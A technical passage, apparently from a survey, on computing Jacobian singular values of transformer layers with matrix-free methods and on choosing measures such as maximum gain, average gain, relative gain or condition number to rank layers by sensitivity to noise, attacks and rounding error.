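Passing the test in step 4 guarantees only that s² is close to the square of some singular value, which need not be the largest. This matters in high dimensions, where a random starting vector has only a very small component along v₁. Suppose a 512-token Jacobian has one singular value of 1.1 and 2.1 million equal to 1. The test would succeed on the first iteration with s ≈ 1. s would still be about 1.00 after 10 iterations and would be close to 1.10 only after about 50. Real spectra are less extreme, but requiring a minimum number of iterations is a safeguard that adds little computation.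 *Chaos in reason* runs 50 iterations for the attention Jacobian.

The estimate s is the factor by which the Jacobian stretches one particular unit vector, so apart from rounding error it never exceeds σmax. It is therefore safe to repeat the run from a second random start and keep the larger result. If the two results disagree, at least one run hasn't converged. Stopping too early always underestimates a layer's sensitivity, by an amount that varies between layers.

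*Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) avoids most of the iterations by starting from the previous result. The products of weight matrices it tracks change so slowly during training that one iteration per forward pass is enough. Jacobians don't change gradually like this between unrelated sentences, so a fresh random start is safer for each new text.

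The appendix to Castin and colleagues' paper gives steps like those above but uses wᵀv to estimate the norm. This value converges to σmax², as their main text implies, so a program that follows the appendix needs to take the square root at the end.

A more serious error is to leave out the transpose. The pseudocode for attention Jacobians in *Temporal Anchoring in Deepening Embedding Spaces* (2025) repeats only the JVP, although the routine beside it for weight matrices correctly uses both products. Repeatedly multiplying by J alone estimates the magnitude of J's largest eigenvalue instead of σmax. For the earlier matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), the JVP-only estimate starting from (0, 1) is 10.05 at the first step, 1.99 at the second and 1.11 at the tenth, approaching the eigenvalue of 1, while σmax is about 10.1. If J is symmetric, the JVP alone still gives σmax. Fernando and Guitchounts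 found Llama's late layers much closer to symmetric than its early ones, so the error would probably vary with depth and could change how the layers rank.

Comparing the result with one computed from an explicit matrix on a small case catches such mistakes. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* did this for a fully connected network with 784 inputs and found its matrix-free estimate accurate.

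### Several leading values

Power iteration keeps only the latest vector, whereas the Lanczos method keeps them all and finds the best estimates in the space they span. It uses the same two products per step, usually needs far fewer steps, and returns several leading singular values together. In the two-dimensional example above, it would be exact after two steps because two vectors span the plane. The main complication is rounding error, which gradually makes the stored vectors less perpendicular and causes the method to report copies of values it has already found. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents this. For 512 tokens, each vector takes 8.4 MB, so storing 50 of them is not a problem.

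Lanczos is the better choice when σ₂ is close to σ₁ or when the leading values have to be accurate. Randomised SVD suits a GPU better, because it sends a whole block of vectors through the layer at once:

1. Multiply J by k random directions, plus a few spare ones.
2. Multiply the results by Jᵀ and then by J a few times, restoring right angles between the vectors as you go. This strengthens the leading directions, as in power iteration.
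3. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the resulting outputs. Compute QᵀJ with VJPs, and take the SVD of this matrix, which has only as many rows as there were directions.

The singular values of QᵀJ approximate the leading singular values of J. A few random directions contain only a small part of each leading direction, so the singular values of the first block of products are not good approximations.

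Chung and Kim used a method of this kind on whole image encoders, with 32 directions, 5 power iterations and 100 images. It took 5 to 10 minutes per model on one GPU. Their count of responsive directions, (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², can't exceed the number of singular values in the sum, which was 32. Randomly initialised encoders averaged 30.9, close to this limit, so the count probably understates how much training lowers the rank. The number of directions has to be considerably larger than any rank one hopes to measure.

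### Average gain from random vectors

The Frobenius norm needs no iteration. Let r be a vector whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

‖J‖F² = average of ‖Jr‖² over all such r.

‖Jr‖² is the sum of (JᵀJ)ᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ over all i and j. Since rᵢrⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ and is always 1 when they are equal, the average of ‖Jr‖² is the sum of the diagonal entries of JᵀJ, which equals ‖J‖F². For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), r = (1, 1) gives 13 and r = (1, −1) gives 5. Their average is 9, which is 2² + 1² + 2². The identity is usually credited to Hutchinson. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses it in a proof that small changes to the input can flip the output of random convolutional networks.

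In practice one draws m random vectors, averages ‖Jr‖², divides by the number of inputs and takes the square root to get the average gain. The relative standard error of the estimate of ‖J‖F² is at most

√(2/m) × √(Σσᵢ⁴)/Σσᵢ².

With m vectors, the error falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many vectors. The error is also smaller when many singular values contribute to ‖J‖F² than when one dominates. For example, if one of 4,096 singular values is 100 and the rest are 1, 100 vectors give an error of up to 10% in ‖J‖F² and about 5% in the average gain. If 400 equal singular values made up nearly all of the total, 100 vectors would give an error of about 0.7% in ‖J‖F².

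Since J and Jᵀ have the same Frobenius norm, VJPs with random output vectors work equally well. The number of inputs must be that of the function being differentiated, which for a full sequence is the number of tokens times the width.

For one 512-token passage through one layer of width 4,096, the costs compare as follows.

| Method | Result | Derivative passes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | All singular values | 2.1 million | 17.6 TB |
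| Randomised SVD, 32 directions, 5 power iterations | Up to 32 leading values | 384 | About 270 MB per block |
| Power iteration, 50 iterations | σmax | 100 | A few vectors of 8.4 MB |
| Random ±1 vectors, m = 100 | ‖J‖F and average gain | 100 | A few vectors of 8.4 MB |

### Why the smallest value costs more

Multiplying by JᵀJ strengthens the directions that J stretches most, so the direction of the smallest singular value is the first to disappear. Power iteration could find that direction by using the inverse of JᵀJ, but each step would require solving a system of linear equations. A solver that uses only products, such as conjugate gradients, may need a number of steps roughly proportional to the condition number. Fernando and Guitchounts measured condition numbers near 10⁶ in Llama's early layers. For one token, writing out the matrix takes only 4,096 passes, so the iterative method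 could easily be slower.

Power iteration on σmax²I − JᵀJ, whose largest eigenvalue corresponds to J's smallest singular value, can also find that value, but it converges slowly because J's small singular values all give nearly equal eigenvalues. If σmax is 10 and the two smallest singular values are 0.1 and 0.01, the corresponding eigenvalues are 99.99 and 99.9999. Each iteration shrinks the unwanted component by only 0.01% relative to the wanted one, so reducing it to about a third takes roughly 10,000 iterations. The smallest singular value is therefore usually computed from the full matrix J, though 32-bit rounding error can still be larger than the value itself.

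### Upper bounds and the order of layers

There is a bound on σmax that uses nothing but sums:

σmax ≤ √(‖J‖₁‖J‖∞),

where ‖J‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column and ‖J‖∞ is the largest in any row. It holds because σmax² is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which can't exceed ‖JᵀJ‖₁, and this in turn is at most ‖Jᵀ‖₁‖J‖₁ = ‖J‖∞‖J‖₁.

For diag(3, 0.5) the bound is 3, which is exact. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), the bound is 3 and σmax is 2.56. The bound can be much looser in high dimensions. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have entries that are all 1/64 or −1/64, with signs chosen to make the columns perpendicular. Each column has length 1, so the matrix preserves the length of every change and σmax is 1. The absolute values in each row and column sum to 64, so the bound is 64. For a matrix of that size with independent Gaussian entries, the bound is more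 than 25 times σmax.

The bound can rank layers in the wrong order because the factor by which it exceeds the largest singular value depends on how the entries of J are arranged. A constant factor of 25 would leave the ranking unchanged. A layer with J = 2I doubles every change and has a bound of 2, so it ranks far below the length-preserving matrix, whose bound is 64. The bound also saves little computation, since taking absolute values requires the entries of J, and power iteration is fast once those are stored. A comparison of vision-transformer layers has nevertheless relied on the bound.

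Bounds computed from weights take less compute and can be even looser. The *SpecFormer* (2024) bound for an attention step with N tokens contains the factor N(N + 1), whereas the bound of Castin and colleagues grows roughly as √N. Going from 50 to 200 tokens multiplies the first by about 16 and the second by about 2. With N fixed, the *SpecFormer* factor is the same for every layer, so the ranking of layers depends on the size of their weight matrices and the limit assumed for their inputs, not on where attention goes in a given text.

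### Practical failures

Most fast implementations of attention are fused kernels, single GPU programs that never store the full table of attention scores. The best known, described in *FlashAttention* (2022), has a hand-written backward pass, so VJPs work. According to *Channel Match* (2026), the stock version lacks the forward-mode derivative needed for JVPs, while plain PyTorch attention provides one but stores the full score table.

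For 512 tokens and 32 heads, that table has 8.4 million entries and takes 34 MB in 32-bit numbers, so switching to plain attention is the simplest remedy. At 32,768 tokens, the table would take about 137 GB. *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models* (2024) gives a way to compute the JVP block by block without the table. *Channel Match* and *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) present their own kernels for training problems that need JVPs, such as image or 3D generation. Computing JVPs with two backward passes may also fail here, because it requires differentiating the hand-written backward pass.

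Sixteen-bit arithmetic causes a different problem. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0005 apart in FP16 and 0.004 apart in bfloat16. Estimating Jv by perturbing the input and rerunning the layer can therefore fail if the perturbation is smaller than this spacing, because rounding can remove it. *Chaos in reason* found such a lower limit when it shrank its perturbations. Automatic differentiation avoids that loss, but rounding still makes the computed JVP and VJP slightly inconsistent with each other, and power iteration can then stall before it meets a strict tolerance. Fernando and Guitchounts first converted each layer to 32-bit numbers, which is easy when processing one layer at a time.

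Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training and scales up the rest, must be off. Otherwise each call to the layer uses a different random pattern, so the JVP and the VJP may belong to different matrices and the iteration never converges. FlashAttention regenerates the same pattern for its backward pass, but the next forward call still draws a new one. Dropout also biases the average gain. At a rate of 10%, it multiplies the surviving entries by 1/0.9, which makes the expected squared norm of its output 11% larger than that of its input.

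One test detects several of these faults. For random vectors u and v, the dot product of u with Jv must equal the dot product of Jᵀu with v, up to rounding. If they differ, the program has a dropout, precision or kernel problem, or is computing Jv and Jᵀu from different functions.

Using too few inputs can give a misleading ranking of the layers, even if the program is correct. In *Chaos in reason*, a few outlier tokens noticeably inflated the mean expansion of the MLP steps in the second and third layers. The median is less sensitive to such outliers. If the values for one layer are roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of their median is about 0.93 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) divided by √N for N independent inputs. With 10 inputs that is 29% of the interquartile range, and with 1,000 it is 3%. Neighbouring tokens from one passage are not independent, so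 1,000 tokens from two articles give a much less precise median than 1,000 tokens each from a different article.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recompute the singular values. This includes the exact model and checkpoint, the points where the layer's input and output are taken, and whether the skip connection and normalisation lie between them. It also includes how many tokens the layer received, which of them the derivative covers, the source and number of the inputs, the numerical precision, and the method with its stopping rule. The result for each layer should be a median with a measure of spread. Fernando and Guitchounts give the interquartile range, and *Chaos in reason* shades the middle 50% and 80% of values.

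A complete description can be short: "We computed σmax for layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, from the residual stream before the attention normalisation to the residual stream after the MLP addition, with all 512 tokens included. We used power iteration in 32-bit precision, with at least 50 iterations, a tolerance of 0.01 and two random starts. We report the median and interquartile range over 200 separate WikiText passages."

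## Turning singular values into a ranking of layers

Each layer has many singular values, so ranking the layers requires choosing one number to sort by. The right choice depends on whether the concern is random noise, a deliberate attack, typos or rounding error.

### Three layers, three winners

Consider three layers of width 4,096.

| Layer | Singular values | σmax | Average gain | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
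| A | One of 20, the rest 1 | 20 | 1.05 | 20 |
| B | All 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| C | One of 3, one of 0.000001, the rest 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 3,000,000 |

Layer A ranks first by σmax, layer B by average gain, and layer C by κ. C ranks first by κ because it shrinks a single direction almost to zero, but it leaves the length of a typical perturbation unchanged. The next section explains why ranking by κ is so often wrong at this width.

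The choice between A and B is harder, because it depends on how much of the incoming change lies along A's one sensitive direction. If p is that direction's share of the change's squared length, A multiplies the squared length by 400p + (1 − p), while B always multiplies it by 4. A therefore amplifies the change more than B once p exceeds 3/399, or about 0.75%. A random change has an average share of 1/4,096, or 0.024%, so B amplifies pure noise much more. But a change with a share of 0.75% is still 85° from the sensitive direction. Earlier layers could easily tilt the noise that far, and then the ranking by average gain would be wrong.

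If S is the covariance matrix of the noise that reaches the layer, the mean squared gain is tr(JSJᵀ)/tr(S). When all directions are equally likely, this equals the square of the average gain. We can estimate it with the same method by drawing the test vectors r from the actual noise, instead of using random ±1 entries, and dividing the mean of ‖Jr‖² by the mean of ‖r‖².

### Growth relative to the residual stream

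Suppose the residual stream has length 10 before a layer and length 40 after it, and the layer's σmax is 2. A change of length 0.1 is 1% of the input. After the layer, the change has length at most 0.2, which is 0.5% of the output, so its relative size falls by at least half even if its length doubles.

The relative gain takes this into account:

relative gain = σmax × ‖x‖/‖f(x)‖.

Here it is 2 × 10/40 = 0.5. Numerical analysts call this quantity the relative condition number of a function. It differs from the matrix condition number κ, which depends only on the matrix.

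A perturbation's size relative to the residual stream matters in a pre-norm transformer because normalisation makes the next layer less sensitive when its input has a larger norm. Most such models also normalise the last layer's output before computing scores for the next word. Ranking layers by relative gain instead of σmax can reverse their order. A layer with σmax = 3 that increases the stream's norm from 10 to 40 has a relative gain of 0.75, while a layer with σmax = 1.5 that increases it from 40 to 44 has a relative gain of 1.36.

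When you multiply the relative gains of all the layers, the intermediate lengths cancel, leaving the product of the σmax values times ‖x₀‖/‖x_L‖, where x₀ is the first layer's input and x_L is the last layer's output. Compared with σmax, relative gain therefore mostly changes each layer's share of the total.

In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured the logarithm of relative gain in two small open models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. The measurements used power iteration on each layer with 16 tokens of context, at checkpoints from the random starting weights to the end of training. Averaged over layers and eight prompts, the logarithm rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger. Typical relative gain therefore rose from about 2 in both models to about 10 in the smaller and 9 in the larger, so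 the trained layers' high σmax isn't just a side effect of longer vectors.

For a whole sequence, ‖x‖ combines all the tokens, so one very long token can make a layer's relative gain misleadingly small. Sixteen tokens of length 10 have a combined length of 40. If a layer lengthens one of them to 1,000, the combined length becomes about 1,001 and the layer's relative gain falls 25-fold, although the other 15 vectors are no longer than before and just as easy to disturb. Farid notes that trained transformers have a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Comparing each token's change with that token's own length is safer.

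### Why single-layer gains don't multiply

If a layer with Jacobian diag(10, 0.1) feeds a layer with Jacobian diag(0.1, 10), the product is the identity, so every perturbation keeps its original length, even though multiplying the two σmax values gives a bound of 100. If diag(10, 0.1) instead feeds a copy of itself, the product is diag(100, 0.01), which reaches the bound by amplifying some perturbations 100 times. Every layer in both stacks has singular values 10 and 0.1, so rankings based on those values alone cannot distinguish the stack that amplifies perturbations from the one that does not.

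The two stacks differ in alignment, meaning how well the directions that one layer's output favours match the directions to which the next layer is sensitive. Writing each Jacobian as UΣVᵀ gives

J₂J₁ = U₂Σ₂(V₂ᵀU₁)Σ₁V₁ᵀ.

The entries of V₂ᵀU₁ are the cosines of the angles between the first layer's output directions and the second layer's input directions. If this matrix is the identity, the two layers' corresponding gains multiply. In the harmless stack, it swaps the two directions, so the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretched.

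In wide layers, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two copies of layer A are applied in sequence, and the cosine between the first copy's high-gain output direction and the second copy's sensitive direction is 1/64, the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The combined σmax is then only about 23, although the bound is 400.

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* measures alignment in real models with a coupling matrix that is close to diagonal when two layers' Jacobians share their leading singular directions. The version relevant to amplification compares one layer's output directions with another's input directions.

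Farid measured the overall effect of misalignment by dividing the logarithm of the whole stack's σmax by the sum of the layers' log σmax values. A ratio of 1 would mean that every layer passes its most stretched direction on to the next layer's most sensitive one. Over the course of training, Pythia-70M's ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.36, and Pythia-160M's fell from 0.52 to 0.22. Converting the rounded logarithms for the smaller model back into gains gives these approximate values:

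| Pythia-70M, all 6 layers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' σmax values | 2,400 | 90 million |
| σmax of the whole stack | 185 | 735 |

Training raised the product of the single-layer values roughly 40,000-fold but the actual worst-case gain only about fourfold, so almost none of the sensitivity that individual layers gained built up across the stack. Two small models and eight short prompts are weak evidence about large models, and Farid leaves open whether the ratio predicts robustness. Still, the gap is wide enough that it would be unwise to treat a layer's σmax as its contribution to the total gain.

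Long products also tend to stretch a few directions much more than the rest. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) studied products of random weight matrices in which on/off gates set some of the outputs to zero, a simplified model of networks without skip connections. They proved that the i-th singular value of a product of L layers grows or shrinks roughly as e^(γᵢL), with a different rate γᵢ for each of the leading values. If the first two rates differ by 0.1, then after 32 layers the second singular value is about 4% of the first. They also showed that when the singular values are far enough apart, the leading singular directions of successive products line up. A change that has passed through many such layers ends up along much the same few directions wherever it started.

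Skip connections preserve the other directions better, so the effect may be weaker in transformers. However, Golden found that the dimensionality of the cumulative map falls steadily with depth, which the section on measured layer profiles discusses.

### The gain along the change that arrives

If you know which changes matter, you can avoid the bound altogether. Let δ be the change at the model's input and δₗ the change that reaches layer l. The layer's gain along that change is

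gₗ = ‖Jₗδₗ‖/‖δₗ‖.

For a small δ, the product of the gₗ over all layers is exactly the factor by which the whole stack stretches δ, because each layer's output change is the next layer's input change. The logarithms of the gₗ therefore add up to the logarithm of that factor, and log gₗ is layer l's share of the total. All the gₗ can be computed with a single Jacobian-vector product through the network by recording the length of the change after every layer.

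In the stack whose product is the identity, the shares depend on the change:

| Change at the input | Gain of the first layer | Gain of the second layer | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first coordinate | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Along the second coordinate | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Equally along both | 7.07 | 0.14 | 1 |

Neither layer is more sensitive in general. Ranking layers by gₗ requires averaging log gₗ over a sample of the changes of interest, and the ranking holds only for changes of that kind.

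### From a layer to the output

The layer-to-output Jacobian is the product of the Jacobians of all later layers:

Kₗ = J_L … Jₗ₊₁.

σmax(Kₗ) is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can stretch a change in the output of layer l. Sorting by it ranks where a change could do the most harm, not which layers amplify most. Because Kₗ₋₁ = KₗJₗ, the ratio σmax(Kₗ₋₁)/σmax(Kₗ) measures how much the worst-case effect on the output grows when a change must also pass through layer l. This ratio can't exceed σmax(Jₗ), and it is much smaller when later layers undo the stretching. In the identity example, it is 0.1 for the first layer and 10 for the second.

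Kₗ is the identity after the last layer, and Ostrow and colleagues point out that it gets closer to the identity as l approaches the output. A low σmax for Kₗ late in the network may therefore mean only that few layers remain.

They computed exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They used 96 prompts, including Swahili Wikipedia articles, recipes and contract clauses, which gave 768 matrices per model. They kept the top 100 singular values of each matrix, because the smaller ones might be noise, and fitted power laws to the spectra. In a power law, the k-th singular value is proportional to k raised to some negative power, so sensitivity decreases gradually instead of dropping after one outlier as it does in layer A.

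Each of these Jacobians relates one token's vector in the middle layer to the next token's vector in the last layer. No skip connection links two different tokens, so the matrix has no identity part, and a layer that moved nothing between tokens would give singular values of zero instead of one. The singular values therefore measure how perturbing a token affects the next one, not how well the perturbation survives at its own position.

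The main subject of the paper is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, the tool that averages such matrices over texts and token positions. The theory starts from the response of the average to a unit input direction v:

‖J̄v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average stretching along v. The factor ρ_τ(v), between 0 and 1, measures how consistent the response is across later token positions, and ρ_c(v) does the same across texts. The lens's largest singular value is the maximum of a(v)ρ_τ(v)ρ_c(v) over all directions v. A direction with a stretching of 10 but consistencies of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 1, so it ranks below a direction with a stretching of 2 and perfect consistency. This score suits a tool meant to find stable concepts, but a ranking of sensitivity needs a(v) alone.

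To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track hidden states in an artificial task. When they varied how long the states persisted, the lens ordered the states by a(v) in every training run, as predicted. They haven't tested the three factors separately in large language models.

To study changes of answer, the last step is to replace the output vector with a single number m, the gap between the scores of the top word and the runner-up. One backward pass gives the gradient of m with respect to every layer's output. To first order, the smallest change to layer l's output that closes the gap has length m divided by the length of that layer's gradient. If m is 2 and the gradient has length 0.5, a change of length 4 in the right direction flips the answer. A change of length 4 in a random direction would typically move the gap by only 4 × 0.5/64, or about 0.03.

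### Growth rates over depth

Lyapunov exponents come from the study of dynamical systems such as the weather, where they measure how fast two nearly identical starting states drift apart. The classical exponent is a limit over infinite time. Transformers have a fixed number of layers, so Ostrow and colleagues use finite-time Lyapunov exponents instead:

χᵢ(T) = (1/T) log sᵢ(T),

where sᵢ(T) is the i-th singular value of the Jacobian across T layers. A value of zero means no growth along that direction, and a value of 0.1 means growth of about 10.5% per layer. Pythia-70M's trained stack, in Farid's measurements, had a largest exponent of about 1.1, or roughly a threefold stretching per layer.

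Dividing by T makes models of different depths comparable, but it can distort comparisons between starting layers within one model. Suppose a change after layer 8 of a 32-layer model can grow 20-fold by the output, and a change after layer 28 can grow fourfold. The exponents are 0.12 and 0.35, so the later layer ranks higher, although a change after the earlier one can have five times the effect on the output. The undivided σmax(Kₗ) is a better measure of damage at the output. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026), which applies the exponents to networks with continuous depth, notes that over short spans the exponents can depend substantially on the calculation's starting matrix. Starting from the identity, as the formula above does, treats all directions equally.

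The averaged partial Jacobian norm is the counterpart for typical growth. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, defines it for the Jacobian J between any two depths of a model with n tokens of width d:

(1/nd) × average of ‖J‖F² over random starting weights.

This is the square of the average gain, averaged over random draws of the weights. The forward version measures gain from the input to layer l, and the backward version measures it from layer l to the output. Plotting either one against depth shows where typical changes grow.

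Alekseev derived the curve for untrained transformers. In his simplest version, attention steps leave the norm unchanged, and each MLP step multiplies it by 1 plus a term that depends on q, the mean square of the residual stream's entries. With LayerNorm, this term is proportional to 1/q. Since q grows in proportion to depth, the multiplier at layer l is about 1 + c/l for some constant c, and the norm grows only as a power of depth. Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a tanh-like function, which changes the multiplier to about 1 + c/√l. With c = 1, a hundred layers then multiply the norm by about 15 million, compared with 101 for LayerNorm. In a 128-layer vision transformer given real images, the theory's predictions for the middle and deep layers were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values.

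A trained model has only one set of weights, so the average has to be over inputs instead. Alekseev obtains the backward norm by dividing the norm for the whole network by the forward norm, which assumes that successive layers' growth factors multiply. This is a good approximation for random weights, but it can fail for trained layers because they may be aligned or misaligned. In the identity example, each layer has an average gain of 7.07 and the product is 50, but the true gain is 1. Both versions should therefore be computed directly from random vectors.

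### Random noise and chosen changes

A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny chosen change, so a ranking based on noise tests may be a poor guide to attacks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, for a single weighted sum of d inputs, random noise has to be about √d times as long as a chosen change to flip the answer, so the advantage described earlier applies here too. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, curves only slightly. It also showed that the factor is √(d/m) for an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. With 4,096 inputs, the factor is 64 for pure noise, 16 if the attacker controls 16 random directions, and 4 if the attacker controls 256.

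A layer's worst-case and average gains can differ in the same way. The worst-case gain is between 1 and √n times the average, where n is the number of inputs. The ratio is about 19 for layer A, 1 for B and 3 for C. If an attacker can make only certain changes to the input, the worst-case gain is σmax(JQ), where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the allowed changes.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a team that includes the mathematician Desmond Higham, showed how unlikely noise is to reveal such a weakness. Suppose an image with n inputs lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, and a tester adds random changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ. The probability that one of them flips the answer is at most

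½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have n = 3,072. The limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for noise up to five times as long as the shortest attack, and about 10⁻⁷ for noise up to ten times as long.

They then attacked real image classifiers with a gradient method and tried 2,000 random changes on each image where an attack succeeded. For the smaller image sets, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes and reported the median over pairs.

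| Test images | Inputs | Images with a successful attack | Of those, flipped by noise up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | 1.4% |

Noise became less effective as the number of inputs grew, as the theory predicts, but it flipped far more images than a flat boundary would allow. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the attack should flip at most about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they flipped 40.6%. Either the boundaries bend towards many images, or the gradient method missed shorter attacks. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting failure rates.

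The argument depends on the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and the chance that random noise changes the answer stays fixed. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with large random noise gave little protection against attacks and greatly reduced accuracy. A layer ranking meant for defence against attacks must therefore be based on σmax or real attacks, however many noise samples are available.

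### Rounding error

A typo enters once, at the input, but rounding adds a new error in every layer. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) bounds the total by following both parts through each step: the error that the step itself adds, and the error it inherits, multiplied by the step's relative gain. To first order, the final error is the sum of Kₗrₗ over all layers, where rₗ is the rounding error in the output of layer l. If hₗ is that output and u is the relative precision of the number format, rₗ has a length of roughly u‖hₗ‖. Its largest effect relative to the final vector h_L is then about

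u × σmax(Kₗ) × ‖hₗ‖/‖h_L‖,

which is u times the relative gain of everything after layer l.

Multiplying bounds layer by layer gives far more pessimistic results. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) bounds the growth in each sub-block by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the spectral norm of the Jacobian of what the sub-block adds. With 64 sub-blocks and ρ = 0.5 in each, the product is about 186 billion, far too large to help predict the error of a working model. *LAMP* (2026) notes that these worst-case bounds grow exponentially with depth and focuses instead on controlling the error at each step. There is also no reason to expect rounding errors to line up with the most sensitive direction, so replacing σmax(Kₗ) with the average gain of Kₗ gives a more realistic estimate of their effect.

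### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Measure for ranking layers | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Average gain | If earlier layers have shaped the noise, sample the noise that actually arrives |
| Deliberate attack | σmax to find candidates, then the gain along real attacks | A high σmax matters only if the attack can reach that direction and later layers don't undo the stretching |
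| Typos | Gain along the changes that real typos cause, over the whole sequence | A replaced token can be too large a change for J, so compare actual outputs |
| Rounding error | Relative gain from the layer's output to the final output | Use the average gain for typical error and σmax for a guarantee |

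## Why the condition number misleads in thousands of dimensions

The condition number κ is σmax divided by the smallest singular value, σmin. It therefore depends as much on the direction a layer shrinks most as on the direction it stretches most, but amplification depends only on the stretching. With thousands of singular values, σmin is often close to zero for reasons unrelated to sensitivity, and κ then mostly reflects how small σmin is.

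### Where κ is the right measure

Suppose u solves the linear system Au = b, and b contains an error δb. The resulting error in the solution is δu = A⁻¹δb, whose length is at most ‖δb‖/σmin. Since b = Au, the length of b is at most σmax‖u‖. Together these give

‖δu‖/‖u‖ ≤ κ × ‖δb‖/‖b‖.

For A = diag(1, 0.001) and b = (1, 0), the solution of Ax = b is (1, 0). Changing b to (1, 0.001), a change of 0.1%, moves the solution to (1, 1), a change of 100%. The relative error has grown by a factor of 1,000, which is the condition number κ. Solving a system divides by the singular values, so the smallest one amplifies errors the most. A forward pass multiplies by them, so a small singular value shrinks perturbations along its direction.

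κ also affects how fast gradient descent converges. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, give the standard result for a quadratic loss ½wᵀAw, where w is the list of parameters and A describes the curvature. With the best constant step size, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). If κ = 3, the distance at least halves at every step, and ten steps reduce it a thousandfold. If κ = 1,000, the same reduction can take about 3,450 steps, because the steepest direction limits the step size and progress along the shallowest is slow.

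### The argument from κ to robustness

Several papers carry this reasoning over to input perturbations. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, write a fully connected layer as y = Wx, with the bias moved to the left-hand side. A perturbation δx changes y by at most σmax‖δx‖. If W is invertible, y has a length of at least σmin‖x‖, so

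‖δy‖/‖y‖ ≤ κ × ‖δx‖/‖x‖.

The inequality is correct, but it uses σmin only to give a lower bound on the length of y, σmin‖x‖. Its worst case is an input along the direction that W shrinks most and a perturbation along the direction that W stretches most. In a forward pass we know both x and y, so we can compute the relative gain, σmax‖x‖/‖y‖, directly. For W = diag(2, 0.001), κ is 2,000, but at x = (1, 1) the relative gain is only 1.41. The gain comes near 2,000 only if x points almost exactly along the second coordinate.

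For a whole layer, κ can also be far too low, because the output of a nonlinear function is generally not Jx. Even a constant shift can break the inequality. For example, f(x) = x − c has J = I and κ = 1. If c is 0.99 times the current input, the output is only 1% as long as the input, so a 1% change in the input changes the output by 100%.

*Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) calls the relative gain the condition number of the network at an input, and bounds it by the product of the weight matrices' κ values, times a factor for each activation function. Five matrices with κ = 10 contribute a factor of 100,000 to that bound, regardless of how the network behaves on real inputs.

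Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, go further and argue that κ becomes the main limit on robustness when most of a network's weights have been set to zero. Their theorem states that

½ × L/‖W‖ ≤ κ(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between two class scores. For the linear map used in the proof, L is at most 2‖W‖, so the left side never exceeds 1. Since κ is never below 1, the inequality holds for every matrix and places no limit on robustness.

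### What the defence experiments support

Singh and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes weight matrices towards being orthogonal, where κ is 1. They tested the penalty against the single-gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shifts every pixel by the same amount, and compared it with adversarial training, which also trains the network on attacked images. These are their results for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

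| Training | Highest κ of any layer's weights | Accuracy, pixels shifted by 0.1 | Accuracy, pixels shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.56 | 79.1% | 2.4% |
| With the penalty | 3.73 | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial | 121.78 | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 23.49 | 96.6% | 97.9% |

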